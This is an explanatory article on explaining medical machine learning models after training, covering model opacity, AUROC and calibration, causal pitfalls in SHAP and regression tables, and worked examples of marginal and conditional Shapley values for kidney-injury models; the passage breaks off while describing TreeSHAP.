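# Explaining medical machine learning models after training: predictor summaries, single-patient plots and heat maps

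## Why clinical models are opaque and how they are explained after training

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into a probability of a disease or an outcome. Most older models are point scores that a doctor can add up on paper. Many newer ones come from machine learning, in which a computer derives the formula from the records of past patients. These models are often opaque, meaning they are too complex for people to tell how they work as a whole or why they gave a particular output. The usual remedy is to apply a separate procedure to the trained model without changing it. This produces a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour such as a ranking of its inputs or a coloured overlay on an X-ray.

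### A kidney model and a chest X-ray model

Acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, affects about one in five hospitalised adults, according to *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026). Doctors usually recognise it late, because creatinine, the waste product they measure in the blood, can take 24 to 48 hours to rise after the kidneys' filtering rate falls. A model that estimates the risk of kidney injury within the next 48 hours could give them time to act. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues published such a model in 2019, using the records of 703,782 adult patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It predicted 55.8% of all inpatient episodes of acute kidney injury and 90.2% of those that went on to require dialysis, according to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision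 Better?* The data for such models are mostly tabular, with a row for each patient and a column for each predictor, such as age, a blood test or a drug.

In a chest X-ray classifier, the predictors are pixels and the output is the probability of a disease such as pneumonia or Covid-19. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined several Covid-19 classifiers that appeared highly accurate. The philosopher Thomas Grote reports in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) that many of these classifiers relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a pattern is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the disease.

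### Training, testing and two measures of performance

To train a model, developers choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer adjusts these until the outputs match the known outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. A model can fit those patients very well and still do badly on others, because it has also absorbed peculiarities of the patients it was trained on. Developers therefore hold back some records as test data. *Development and validation of a patient-level model to predict dementia*, for example, used a random 75% of persons for training and the remaining 25% for testing, and no person appeared twice. External validation is harder because it tests the model on patients from another hospital or database.

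The most common measure of performance is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Tomašev's model reached 0.921 for kidney injury within 48 hours. The AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk, which the AUROC does not measure. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of patients a risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 of them go on to have the outcome.

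AUROC and calibration both need checking on new patients, as published results for kidney models show. Bakhit and colleagues reviewed 13 models that predict kidney injury 24 to 48 hours ahead. AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 on the developers' own data and from 0.58 to 0.87 on data from elsewhere. Only two of the 13 studies formally assessed calibration, and one of those found that its model overestimated risk. A model with a high AUROC can also produce too many false alerts to be practical on a ward. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* compared models across three groups of patients. The model with the highest AUROC (0.961) would have required clinicians to evaluate between 17.6 and 564 alerts for each true case, while another with an AUROC of 0.924 would have required 1.5 to 2.4.

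### Why some models can be read and others cannot

The Revised Cardiac Risk Index, a score for heart complications after surgery, gives one point for each of six findings, among them heart failure and a raised creatinine. A doctor who sees a score of 3 can name the three findings behind it. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is nearly as plain:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

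Here p is the predicted probability, each x is the value of a predictor and each b is its coefficient. If the coefficient for diabetes is 0.69, diabetes doubles the predicted odds of the outcome (e to the power 0.69 is about 2) if the other predictors stay the same. That holds for every patient, so the list of coefficients already describes the whole model.

Dong, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, point out that additive scores miss nonlinear effects and interactions between predictors. A drug that harms the kidneys mainly in dehydrated patients would be an example of an interaction. Decision trees can represent interactions. A tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient (is creatinine above a certain value? is the patient over 70?) to reach a prediction, and a small tree is as easy to follow as a score. Boosting,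 the method behind many recent clinical models, trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the trees before it, and adds up their outputs.

Summing many trees makes a model too complex for a reader to follow. With 500 trees, each four questions deep, one prediction involves 2,000 comparisons and the addition of 500 numbers. Creatinine may appear in hundreds of those trees, each time with a different cut-off and after different earlier questions, so no single number in the model is the effect of creatinine. Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, used a model of this kind, boosted trees with 61 predictors, to forecast kidney injury in intensive care over the next 24 hours.

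A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function to it and passes the result to the next layer. An X-ray classifier starts from pixels, which have no medical meaning individually, and can use millions of weights. All of these calculations can be inspected in principle. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) grants that a person could trace every unit's response to a new image in a smaller network and so predict the classification. But she argues that the person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. She makes a similar objection to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's proposed test of whether a human can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Someone might do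 this for one easy patient and still not understand the rest of the model.

### Kinds of opacity

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a person may lack about a program:

- **Functional opacity** is ignorance of the rules by which the system as a whole turns inputs into outputs. The developers of a kidney model know their training procedure in full and may still be unable to state the rule that came out of it.
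- **Structural opacity** is ignorance of how the code carries out the algorithm. Creel's example comes from cosmology, where scientists ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that had gone unnoticed until then.
- **Run opacity** is ignorance of what happened in one particular run, including the hardware and the input data. A laboratory that reported creatinine in an unexpected unit would cause an error of this type, and nobody could find it by studying the model alone.

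Creel argues that removing one kind of opacity does not guarantee the removal of another. Grote sets structural opacity aside for medicine and equates the difference between functional and run opacity with the difference between global explanations, which describe a model over many patients, and local explanations, which describe its output for one patient. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because run transparency in Creel's sense includes knowing how people collected the data. Creel cites the risk scores that American courts use, in which the number of prior arrests carries the bias of past policing into the prediction. A local explanation of such a score would list prior arrests as important but would not show the bias behind the number.

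Secrecy and users' lack of training are two further sources of opacity, both outside the model. Epic, a vendor of health record software, sells a proprietary model for kidney injury acquired in hospital. In the only independent evaluation that Bakhit and colleagues found, the model had an AUROC of 0.76 at 48 hours, below the company's own estimates. Users who lack training can find even a plain coefficient table unreadable. Creel leaves both sources aside to concentrate on systems that skilled people cannot understand even with full access. Both matter a good deal to a hospital, but disclosure and teaching are the direct remedies.

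### What opacity endangers

People accept that much of medicine is opaque. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings are poorly understood, and few of them could explain how a CT scanner produces its image. Grote asks why models should be held to a higher standard, and answers that opacity is a problem where it obstructs a purpose. Grote sees two such purposes in clinical medicine.

One reason to explain a model is to make sure that it will work beyond the patients who supplied its training data. Hospitals differ in their patients, their cameras and how they label diagnoses, and such a difference between training and use is called a distribution shift. Its effect on performance can be hard to predict. One intensive care model in the review by Bakhit and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.72 in development, 0.58 in a second database and 0.80 in a Chinese hospital. A model may also rely on a shortcut,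 such as a text marker that goes with Covid-19 in one hospital but may mean nothing in the next. If auditors can see what the model relies on, they have a chance to catch the shortcut before the model reaches patients.

Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise. Developers could instead train on larger and more varied data, or remove misleading cues from the images. But medical datasets are usually small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and there are too many possible cues to remove them all. The case for looking inside the model is therefore practical, since these alternatives are unlikely to be enough on their own.

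The other purpose is good joint decisions by clinician and machine. The two may be about equally accurate, as when a model serves as second reader of a mammogram, or the model may be far more accurate. Grote's example of the latter is predicting kidney failure from health records, because no human can weigh so many predictors at once. In either case the clinician has to decide when to overrule the model, which is difficult without knowing whether its predictors agree with medical knowledge, and most difficult with rare diseases and borderline patients. Grote adds that junior clinicians tend to defer to the machine and may fail to develop their own judgement. Patients have a stake too, but Grote doubts that explanations of single outputs would help them and would prefer that the clinician explain how the model works in general.

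### The tools for explaining a trained model

Explaining models after training is the most common response to these problems, though Grote ultimately prefers models that are interpretable from the start. The tools for explaining trained models fall into three groups.

| Family | Scope | What a user sees | Common methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor summaries | Global | A ranking of predictors, or a curve of predicted risk against one predictor | Permutation importance, SHAP summary plots, partial dependence plots |
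| Single-patient plots | Local | The predictors that raised or lowered one patient's risk | SHAP waterfall plots, LIME |
| Heat maps | Local | One image with the influential regions in colour | Saliency maps, class activation maps |

Permutation importance shuffles one predictor's values among the patients and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. A partial dependence plot shows the average predicted risk as one predictor changes. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and a reference prediction among the predictors. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs close to one patient's. Grote gives a toy example of a LIME result for an intensive care patient at high risk of kidney failure: 25% advanced age, 20% high blood pressure, 15% high creatinine, and so on. A counterfactual explanation gives the changes to one patient's inputs that would change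 the model's output.

SHAP appears in two rows of the table because its values for single patients can be combined into a summary of the whole group. If a paper's methods section mentions only "SHAP", the reader can't tell whether the explanation is global or local. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead sort the tools by whether they need access to the model's internals. Model-specific methods use the splits of a tree or the weights of a network. Model-agnostic methods, such as LIME and permutation importance, use only the data fed into the model and the output it returns, so they work on any model a user can run.

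### How common the practice is

Three reviews from 2026 give counts, and all deal mainly with models built on health records. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered 98 models from 77 studies and classed 62 as black boxes, or opaque models. The original studies named an explanation method for 47 of the 62, including SHAP for 27 and permutation importance for seven. For the other 15, they presented explanatory results without stating how they obtained them. Because the review included only models with a global explanation, its counts can show which methods researchers choose but not how many infection models go unexplained.

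Dong and colleagues reviewed surgical outcome models more broadly and found explanations in 56 of 190 studies (29.5%). SHAP was again the most common method, used in 26 studies, and only three of the 56 explained a deep learning model. The literature search ended in June 2023, so these figures describe older work. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, searched up to April 2026 for models of intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that 64 of 75 studies reported an explanation (about 85%). The later date probably accounts for some of the difference, but the fields differ too, so the two percentages do not show a trend. There is no comparable count for images, but Grote remarks that few papers on medical image recognition omit heat maps.

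The sepsis studies mostly used SHAP and stopped at a global ranking of predictors. Few tied an explanation to a treatment decision or other action for a particular patient, so most of this work does little to help with the joint decisions that concern Grote. It also doesn't settle whether the models work for patients elsewhere. Only 38 of the 75 studies reported calibration, and only 27 reported external validation, which tests a model on independent patients.

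## Choosing the question an explanation must answer

A ranking of predictors, like those in the sepsis studies, describes what a model uses. Readers easily mistake it for an answer to three other questions, each of which needs different evidence: whether to trust the output for a particular patient, what would change that output, and what would change the patient's health.

| Question | Who usually asks it | Evidence that would answer it |
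|---|---|---|
| What does the model use? | Developers and auditors | Attributions and other tests on the model itself |
| Should anyone trust this output? | Clinicians | Accuracy and calibration in similar patients, and a check of this patient's data |
| What would change the output? | Patients who want a different decision, and developers | The model's outputs for altered inputs |
| What would change the patient's health? | Patients, clinicians and medical researchers | Randomised trials, or studies designed to estimate a causal effect |

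### Questions about the model and questions about the patient

A developer who asks whether a chest X-ray classifier relies on text markers is asking about the classifier, not about pneumonia. A clinician whose kidney model puts a patient's risk at 30% needs to know whether that estimate is right, which depends on the model's calibration and on whether the patient's data are correct. An attribution shows which predictors raised the risk. It cannot show that 30% is right, but it can help the clinician check the data. If creatinine accounts for most of the risk, the clinician can check that value first.

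The questions about output and health are easy to confuse because both are "what if" questions. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid-19. The model's predictors include symptoms, so a counterfactual explanation may advise a coughing visitor to take cough drops. This may change the output, but it doesn't affect whether the visitor is infected. Removing symptoms from the model would prevent such advice but make the model less accurate, because symptoms predict infection well. König and colleagues instead restrict the advice to causes of the outcome, such as vaccination, which requires knowing what those causes are. They also point out that someone who wants to contest a decision still needs to know the model's actual grounds for it, including the cough.

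Patients ask about more than the model. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that a patient might reasonably put to a doctor who has used an AI system for a diagnosis, among them how good the system is, who developed it and why the doctor followed its advice. They trace such questions to three motives:

- A patient who wants certainty before a serious decision needs to know how accurate the advice is and why the doctor relied on it.
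- A surprised patient, who expected another diagnosis, needs to hear why the evidence does not support that one. Many systems cannot supply this, because they do not explicitly weigh one diagnosis against another as a doctor does.
- A suspicious patient may be worried about commercial interests or poor training of staff, and may want a second opinion more than any explanation.

Ploug and Holm argue from the concept of explanation and did not interview patients, so their list shows the range of possible questions but not how common each is. In their example of a mismatch, which does not involve AI, a patient asks why an ultrasound scan used a contrast agent. The doctor explains how the agent reflects sound, but the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctor suspected cancer.

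### Describing, predicting and explaining

Statisticians make a similar distinction for models themselves. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates three purposes. Descriptive modelling summarises the patterns in a dataset. Predictive modelling estimates the outcome for new cases from their inputs. Explanatory modelling tests a causal hypothesis, using a model built to match a theory of what causes the outcome. People confuse the three partly because the same regression formula can serve all of them.

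The best model for prediction may not be the best for explanation. Shmueli shows this with the standard breakdown of a model's expected squared error on a new case:

expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + estimation variance

Part of a model's prediction error is the variance of the outcome, which remains even with a perfect model. Bias is the error from choosing the wrong formula, and estimation variance is the error from fitting the formula to a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, whereas one who wants to predict tries to minimise the total error. Suppose the true formula has no bias but so many coefficients that its estimation variance is 4. A simpler, wrong formula with a squared bias of 1 and an estimation variance of 2 adds 3 to the error instead of 4, so it predicts better. High accuracy therefore does not prove that a model correctly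 represents the causes of a disease.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, give a medical example, blood clots in cancer patients. To predict who will develop a clot, an earlier study used an automatic procedure to reduce 20 candidate predictors to two, the site of the tumour and the concentration of D-dimer. D-dimer is a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun, so it is useful for prediction even though it does not cause clots. To find out how far chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot, researchers would need a different model, and no automatic procedure can choose its variables from the data alone. The model would have to include tumour size, which influences both the choice of chemotherapy and the risk of a clot. It would also have to leave out platelet count, because chemotherapy acts partly through platelets and adjusting for them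 would hide part of its effect.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, apply Shmueli's scheme to SHAP, LIME and similar methods. A model in training can use any association that brings its predictions closer to the recorded outcomes, whether or not the association is causal. An account of how the model works therefore describes associations among the patients it was trained on, which in Shmueli's terms is description, although the field calls it explanation. Developers can build causal knowledge into a model, for example to predict a patient's risk with and without a treatment. But Carriero and colleagues note that the assumptions behind a causal reading usually hold for one variable at most, so the results for the other variables in a plot remain descriptive.

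### A simulation with known causes

To show how far a description can stray from the causes, Carriero and colleagues simulated patients according to causal rules that they wrote themselves:

- Smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease.
- Older age causes kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a stay in hospital more likely.
- Diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Insulin itself has no effect on the kidneys.

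They then used XGBoost, a common program for boosted trees, to train a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to diagnose kidney disease. The predictors were smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescription, but not diabetes. The model was good by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 0.80 and good calibration on 100,000 further simulated patients.

The researchers computed SHAP values for all 20,000 patients, using the average prediction as the reference, and plotted them. Insulin ranked first and smoking last, and older patients had lower predicted risks than younger ones. All three results would be wrong if read as claims about kidney disease.

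Smoking came last because, in the simulation, it harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure. Once the model has a patient's blood pressure, smoking adds little or nothing to the prediction. Statisticians call blood pressure in this role an intermediate variable. A doctor who concluded from the plot that smoking hardly matters for the kidneys might stop advising patients to quit, although quitting would have prevented some of the high blood pressure that the model relies on.

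The reversal for age comes from studying only people in hospital. In a hypothetical population, 50 of 1,000 younger adults and 100 of 1,000 older adults have kidney disease. Half of the people with kidney disease are in hospital, and 2% of the other younger adults and 20% of the other older adults are there for different reasons. The hospital then holds 44 younger patients, 25 of whom have kidney disease (57%), and 230 older patients, 50 of whom have it (22%). Older people are twice as likely as younger people to have kidney disease in the population, but less than half as likely in the hospital. Hospital admission is a collider, meaning a variable that two others influence, in this case age and kidney disease. Selecting patients by a collider produces a false association between its causes. The model is right about hospital patients, but applying the pattern elsewhere could do harm, for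 instance if a family doctor concluded that older people need less kidney screening.

Insulin ranked first because it served as a substitute for diabetes, which the model could not use directly. Diabetes is a confounder, a common cause of the predictor and the outcome. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would lose most of its importance if the data included diabetes. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn more generally that a high SHAP value may point to a proxy for something unmeasured. The insulin result is the most dangerous of the three to misread, because doctors can change a prescription. Stopping insulin would not protect anyone's kidneys and would probably make patients with diabetes sicker.

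Carriero and colleagues chose these rules to produce misleading results, so the simulation shows that such results can occur, but not how often. Still, the three structures are common in medicine, and real plots are harder to interpret than this one. The simulation had four predictors and known causes, whereas the intensive care model of Hourani and colleagues had 61 predictors, and nobody has a complete causal diagram for so many.

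### Regression models have the same problem

Replacing the boosted trees with a regression would not have helped. The first table in a medical paper usually describes the patients, and the second often lists adjusted estimates for every variable in a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named the mistake of reading all the rows of that second table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with adjustment for smoking and age:

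log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × HIV + b₂ × smoking + b₃ × age

If age influences smoking, both make HIV infection more likely, and all three affect stroke, then b₁, the coefficient for HIV, measures the whole effect of HIV on stroke. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any harm smoking does through HIV infection, since the model holds HIV status fixed. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects of age through smoking and HIV. All three coefficients are causal effects, but they are not comparable.

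If an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age removes the distortion. But the smoking coefficient now also contains the influence of the unmeasured factor. The age coefficient is biased too, because the regression adjusts for smoking, which is now a collider between age and that factor. So a regression can correctly estimate the effect a researcher designed it to measure while the other coefficients in its table are misleading.

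Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate model for each effect of interest. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, is stricter and says that the coefficients of the adjustment variables are not worth reporting at all. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which illustrates the fallacy with data on almost three million births in California, describes it as still common.

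Arnold and colleagues advise against ranking the predictors of a prediction model in nearly all cases, because the size and even the sign of each coefficient depend on which other predictors are present. This is a strong objection to ranking the causes of a disease, but a weaker one when a developer wants to know what one finished model relies on, since its set of predictors is fixed. In the earlier example, the coefficient of 0.69 for diabetes means that diabetes doubles the *predicted* odds, which is all the developer needs to know. Interpretable models make the calculation visible, which is a real advantage for questions about the calculation but does not help show what would improve a patient's health.

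### Surprising and familiar predictors

Clinicians often judge a model by whether its predictors make medical sense, a test known as face validity. Carriero and colleagues consider explanations a poor basis for this test. For example, risk did fall with age among the patients in the simulation, but a nephrologist would probably call that pattern a mistake. Removing age from the model could make its predictions worse in a similar hospital.

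A surprising sign can even be necessary for good predictions. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their example the reading follows a simple rule:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + random noise

Carbohydrates at one breakfast have no effect on whether the patient has diabetes, but their Shapley values are negative. More carbohydrates lower the predicted probability because a large breakfast is another possible explanation for a high reading. With the 15% rate of diabetes and the amount of noise that Martin and Haufe assume, a reading of 129 implies an 81% probability of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 40, 15% after an intake of 60 and less than 1% after 80. A model that ignored breakfast would make much worse predictions. Martin and Haufe propose a modified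 Shapley value that gives breakfast no importance, but it needs a causal diagram and suits only some purposes. A researcher looking for causes of diabetes would want breakfast to score zero, while a developer checking the model needs to see that it relies heavily on breakfast.

Familiar predictors can mislead more easily than surprising ones, because people are less likely to investigate them. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Their model made the surprising link between more bug reports and more renewals because heavy users both find more bugs and value the product more. Advertising was among the model's top three predictors, as one might expect, although it had no effect on renewals in the simulation. The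 company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product often or had just upgraded, and those customers tended to renew anyway. The plot for one predictor, the state of the economy, did match its true effect, because the economy was unrelated to the other predictors and to any hidden cause. That condition is rare in patient records unless the data come from an experiment.

A sensible list of predictors does not show that the predicted risks are right. Halving every predicted risk would make a model badly wrong without changing its AUROC or its SHAP ranking, which would still have creatinine, age and blood pressure at the top.

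A surprising predictor is still worth investigating, since it may come from a coding error or a shortcut. It helps to find out how the patients came to be in the data, what the predictor might stand in for, and whether the same relation holds where the hospital plans to use the model.

### Writing the question down

Much of this confusion is avoidable if the people who commission an explanation settle a few points before anyone chooses a method.

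1. Name the user and the action that depends on the answer. If no possible answer would change what anyone does, there is no reason to produce the explanation.
2. Write the question as one sentence, with the patients and the comparison in it. "Why is this patient's risk high?" could mean higher than the average inpatient's or higher than yesterday, and the two call for different calculations.
3. Decide whether the sentence concerns what the model uses, trust in an output, a change in the output or a change in health. The planned action usually gives this away: anyone who intends to alter a treatment is asking about health, however they word the question.
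4. Write down the evidence that would answer it. An explanation method is a candidate only if the question is about the model's use of its predictors or its response to different inputs.
5. State what the user may not conclude. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, would make this the duty of whoever provides the explanation, because users cannot be expected to know its limits. One of their sample cards tells a rejected loan applicant how much to save, and adds that a change of job could invalidate the advice.

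Suppose a hospital wants SHAP plots from its kidney model so that pharmacists can decide which drugs to stop. For a pharmacist considering ibuprofen, the question is whether stopping it would lower this patient's risk of kidney injury compared with continuing it. This is a question about health, so the pharmacist should look for the answer in trials and other studies of the drug's effect on the kidneys. The plot could still help with a narrower task, such as checking that the model had an up-to-date list of the patient's drugs. If the hospital adopts it for that, the card beneath the plot should include a warning that a drug's SHAP value, high or low, does not show whether the drug is safe or should be stopped.

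## Breaking down one patient's predicted risk

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods can all explain a single prediction. Each describes a different aspect of the model, so their explanations for the same patient can conflict even when the software computes them all correctly.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which the profit rises when that person joins the colleagues already there. In a prediction model, the predictors take the place of the employees and the predicted risk takes the place of the profit. The value for predictor i is:

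φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- **S** is a set of predictors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of predictors in it. The sum (Σ) runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- **v(S)** is the model's output when only the predictors in S have this patient's values and all others have reference values.
- **v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)** is the change in the output when predictor i also takes the patient's value.
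- **The fraction** is a weight, in which d is the number of predictors and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). Imagine switching the predictors from reference values to the patient's values one at a time, in random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i.

A predictor's Shapley value is therefore the average change it makes over all possible orders. The Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the reference, a property called completeness. In any one order, the changes lead from the reference to the prediction, so they sum to that difference, and averaging over orders does not alter the sum.

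In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and showed that only Shapley values combine completeness, which they call "local accuracy", with two other properties. The first is that a missing predictor gets no credit. The second, consistency, is that a predictor's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the predictor contributes the same or more, whatever the other inputs are. The proof takes v as given, and most disputes about SHAP concern how to define it.

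### A patient with two risk factors

Suppose a kidney model has only two predictors, high creatinine and a drug that is toxic to the kidneys. It predicts these risks of kidney injury:

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal creatinine | 5% | 10% |
| High creatinine | 15% | 40% |

The patient has both risk factors, and the reference is a patient with neither. Two predictors allow two orders:

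| Order | Creatinine adds | Drug adds |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Drug first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 15 |

The attributions sum to 35 percentage points, the difference between 40% and 5%. But in the model, stopping the drug would lower this patient's risk from 40% to 15%, a drop of 25 points, although the drug's attribution is only 15 points. The Shapley value is smaller because it also counts the order in which the drug comes first, when creatinine is still normal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several misreadings that have appeared in applied papers, including the claim that raising a predictor by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution.

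The gap between 15 and 25 comes from an interaction. Creatinine alone adds 10 points and the drug alone adds 5, so the patient's risk would be 20% without the interaction. The remaining 20 points arise only when both are present, and Shapley values split them equally between the two. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) to keep such effects separate. For this patient, those values would be 10 points for creatinine alone, 5 for the drug alone and 20 for the pair. An ordinary SHAP plot shows only 20 for creatinine and 15 for the drug, and a model without any interaction could produce the same plot.

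The result also depends on the reference patient. If that patient already takes the drug and has normal creatinine, the reference risk is 10%. Creatinine now gets 30 points and the drug gets 0, because both patients take it. The model and the patient being explained are the same as before, so the 0 does not mean the drug is harmless.

In practice, the reference is usually a group. The marginal form of SHAP compares the patient with each member of the group and averages the attributions. If half the group have neither risk factor and half take only the drug, creatinine gets 25 percentage points and the drug gets 7.5. These add up to 32.5 points, the difference between the patient's predicted risk of 40% and the group's average of 7.5%.

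The question should determine the reference group. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining an older man's risk of death relative to other older men. The explanation would then attribute little of his risk to age and sex, which is right for that question but misleading for most others. If the question is why a patient's risk is higher than yesterday, the reference should be the same patient's values from yesterday.

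Some software uses zero as the reference value for every predictor, which can be meaningless, since nobody has a creatinine of zero. The result can also depend on how the data are coded. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's output is 10 units lower for men. With a reference of zero, being male contributes −10 if men are coded as 1, but nothing if they are coded as 0.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

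With a reference group, there are two common ways to define v(S), the output when only some of the patient's values are known:

- **Marginal SHAP** keeps the patient's values for S, fills in the others from each member of the reference group in turn, and averages the outputs.
- **Conditional SHAP** averages the outputs only over people who share the patient's values for S.

They give the same result if the predictors are independent, but medical predictors rarely are. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with two predictors that always have the same value, only one of which the model uses. For a medical version, suppose the predictors are a high creatinine and the warning flag that the laboratory attaches to every high creatinine. The model uses only creatinine, and predicts a risk of 30% if it is high and 10% otherwise.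 Half the patients have high creatinine, so the average predicted risk is 20%.

| Known about a high-risk patient | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| Creatinine only | 30% | 30% |
| Flag only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

Marginal SHAP gives creatinine 10 points and the flag 0. Conditional SHAP gives them 5 points each. Knowing the flag is as good as knowing creatinine, so whichever comes first in the order gets all 10 points, and SHAP averages over the possible orders. Both versions satisfy completeness.

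Weaker correlations have the same effect to a lesser degree. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case of a linear model with two standardised predictors, of which the model uses only the second. The unused predictor gets

φ₁ = (ρ / 2) × b₂ × x₁

where ρ is the correlation, b₂ is the coefficient of the predictor in use and x₁ is the patient's value for the unused one. If the correlation is 0.5 and the patient is one standard deviation above average on both, a quarter of the credit goes to a predictor that has no influence on the output.

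Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in patients, so an input's effect can be found by changing it and leaving the others unchanged. Marginal SHAP does this, which is why many authors call it "interventional", although the intervention changes the numbers in the computer, not the patient. Rozenfeld goes further and rejects conditional SHAP altogether. With two predictors, its result equals the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first predictor influences the second and one in which the second influences the first, even if neither influences the other.

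The main drawback of marginal SHAP is that it can create impossible patients. Rozenfeld's example is a child under 16 with a driving licence. A clinical equivalent is a normal creatinine combined with a filtration rate, calculated from creatinine, that indicates kidney failure. The training data contain no such patients, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but marginal SHAP still includes it in the average. Conditional SHAP avoids this but is harder to compute, because few people share a patient's exact values on several predictors. The analyst usually has to train a second model to estimate the averages, and the accuracy of those estimates is difficult to check.

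*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, and reports tests of both versions on two tasks. The first task was to explain a logistic regression for loan defaults. The test set each applicant's highest-ranked predictors to their average values, one at a time, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because, for a linear model, the marginal value is the coefficient times the distance from the average, which is the same change the test made.

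The second task used gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because the fitted model had selected only some genes from each correlated group and conditional SHAP spread the credit over the group. Marginal SHAP closed much of the gap when it was applied to a different type of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes.

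Conditional SHAP can also show that a model has indirect access to a variable its developers left out. In the same 2020 paper, the researchers trained a model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, which was not in the model. The same technique could reveal a stand-in for ethnicity, though the researchers point out that simply checking correlations would too.

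Marginal SHAP is the better default for explaining a clinical model, since the usual question is what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey recommend it for tabular data and suggest adding conditional values when the correlation between predictors is itself meaningful. A third option, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), accounts for how predictors influence one another, but it requires at least partial knowledge of the causal relations among them.

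### Computing SHAP for real models

The formula requires the model's output for every possible set of predictors. The intensive care model of Hourani and colleagues has 61 predictors, so there are 2⁶¹ sets, or more than two billion billion. That is too many to compute one by one, so the software uses a shortcut.

TreeSHAP is a family of fast algorithms for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. To reach one leaf of a tree, the model checks only the few predictors on the path to it, so the algorithm can calculate each leaf's share of the attributions separately and sum them. There are two versions:

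- **Interventional TreeSHAP** compares the patient with every member of a reference group and gives exact marginal values.
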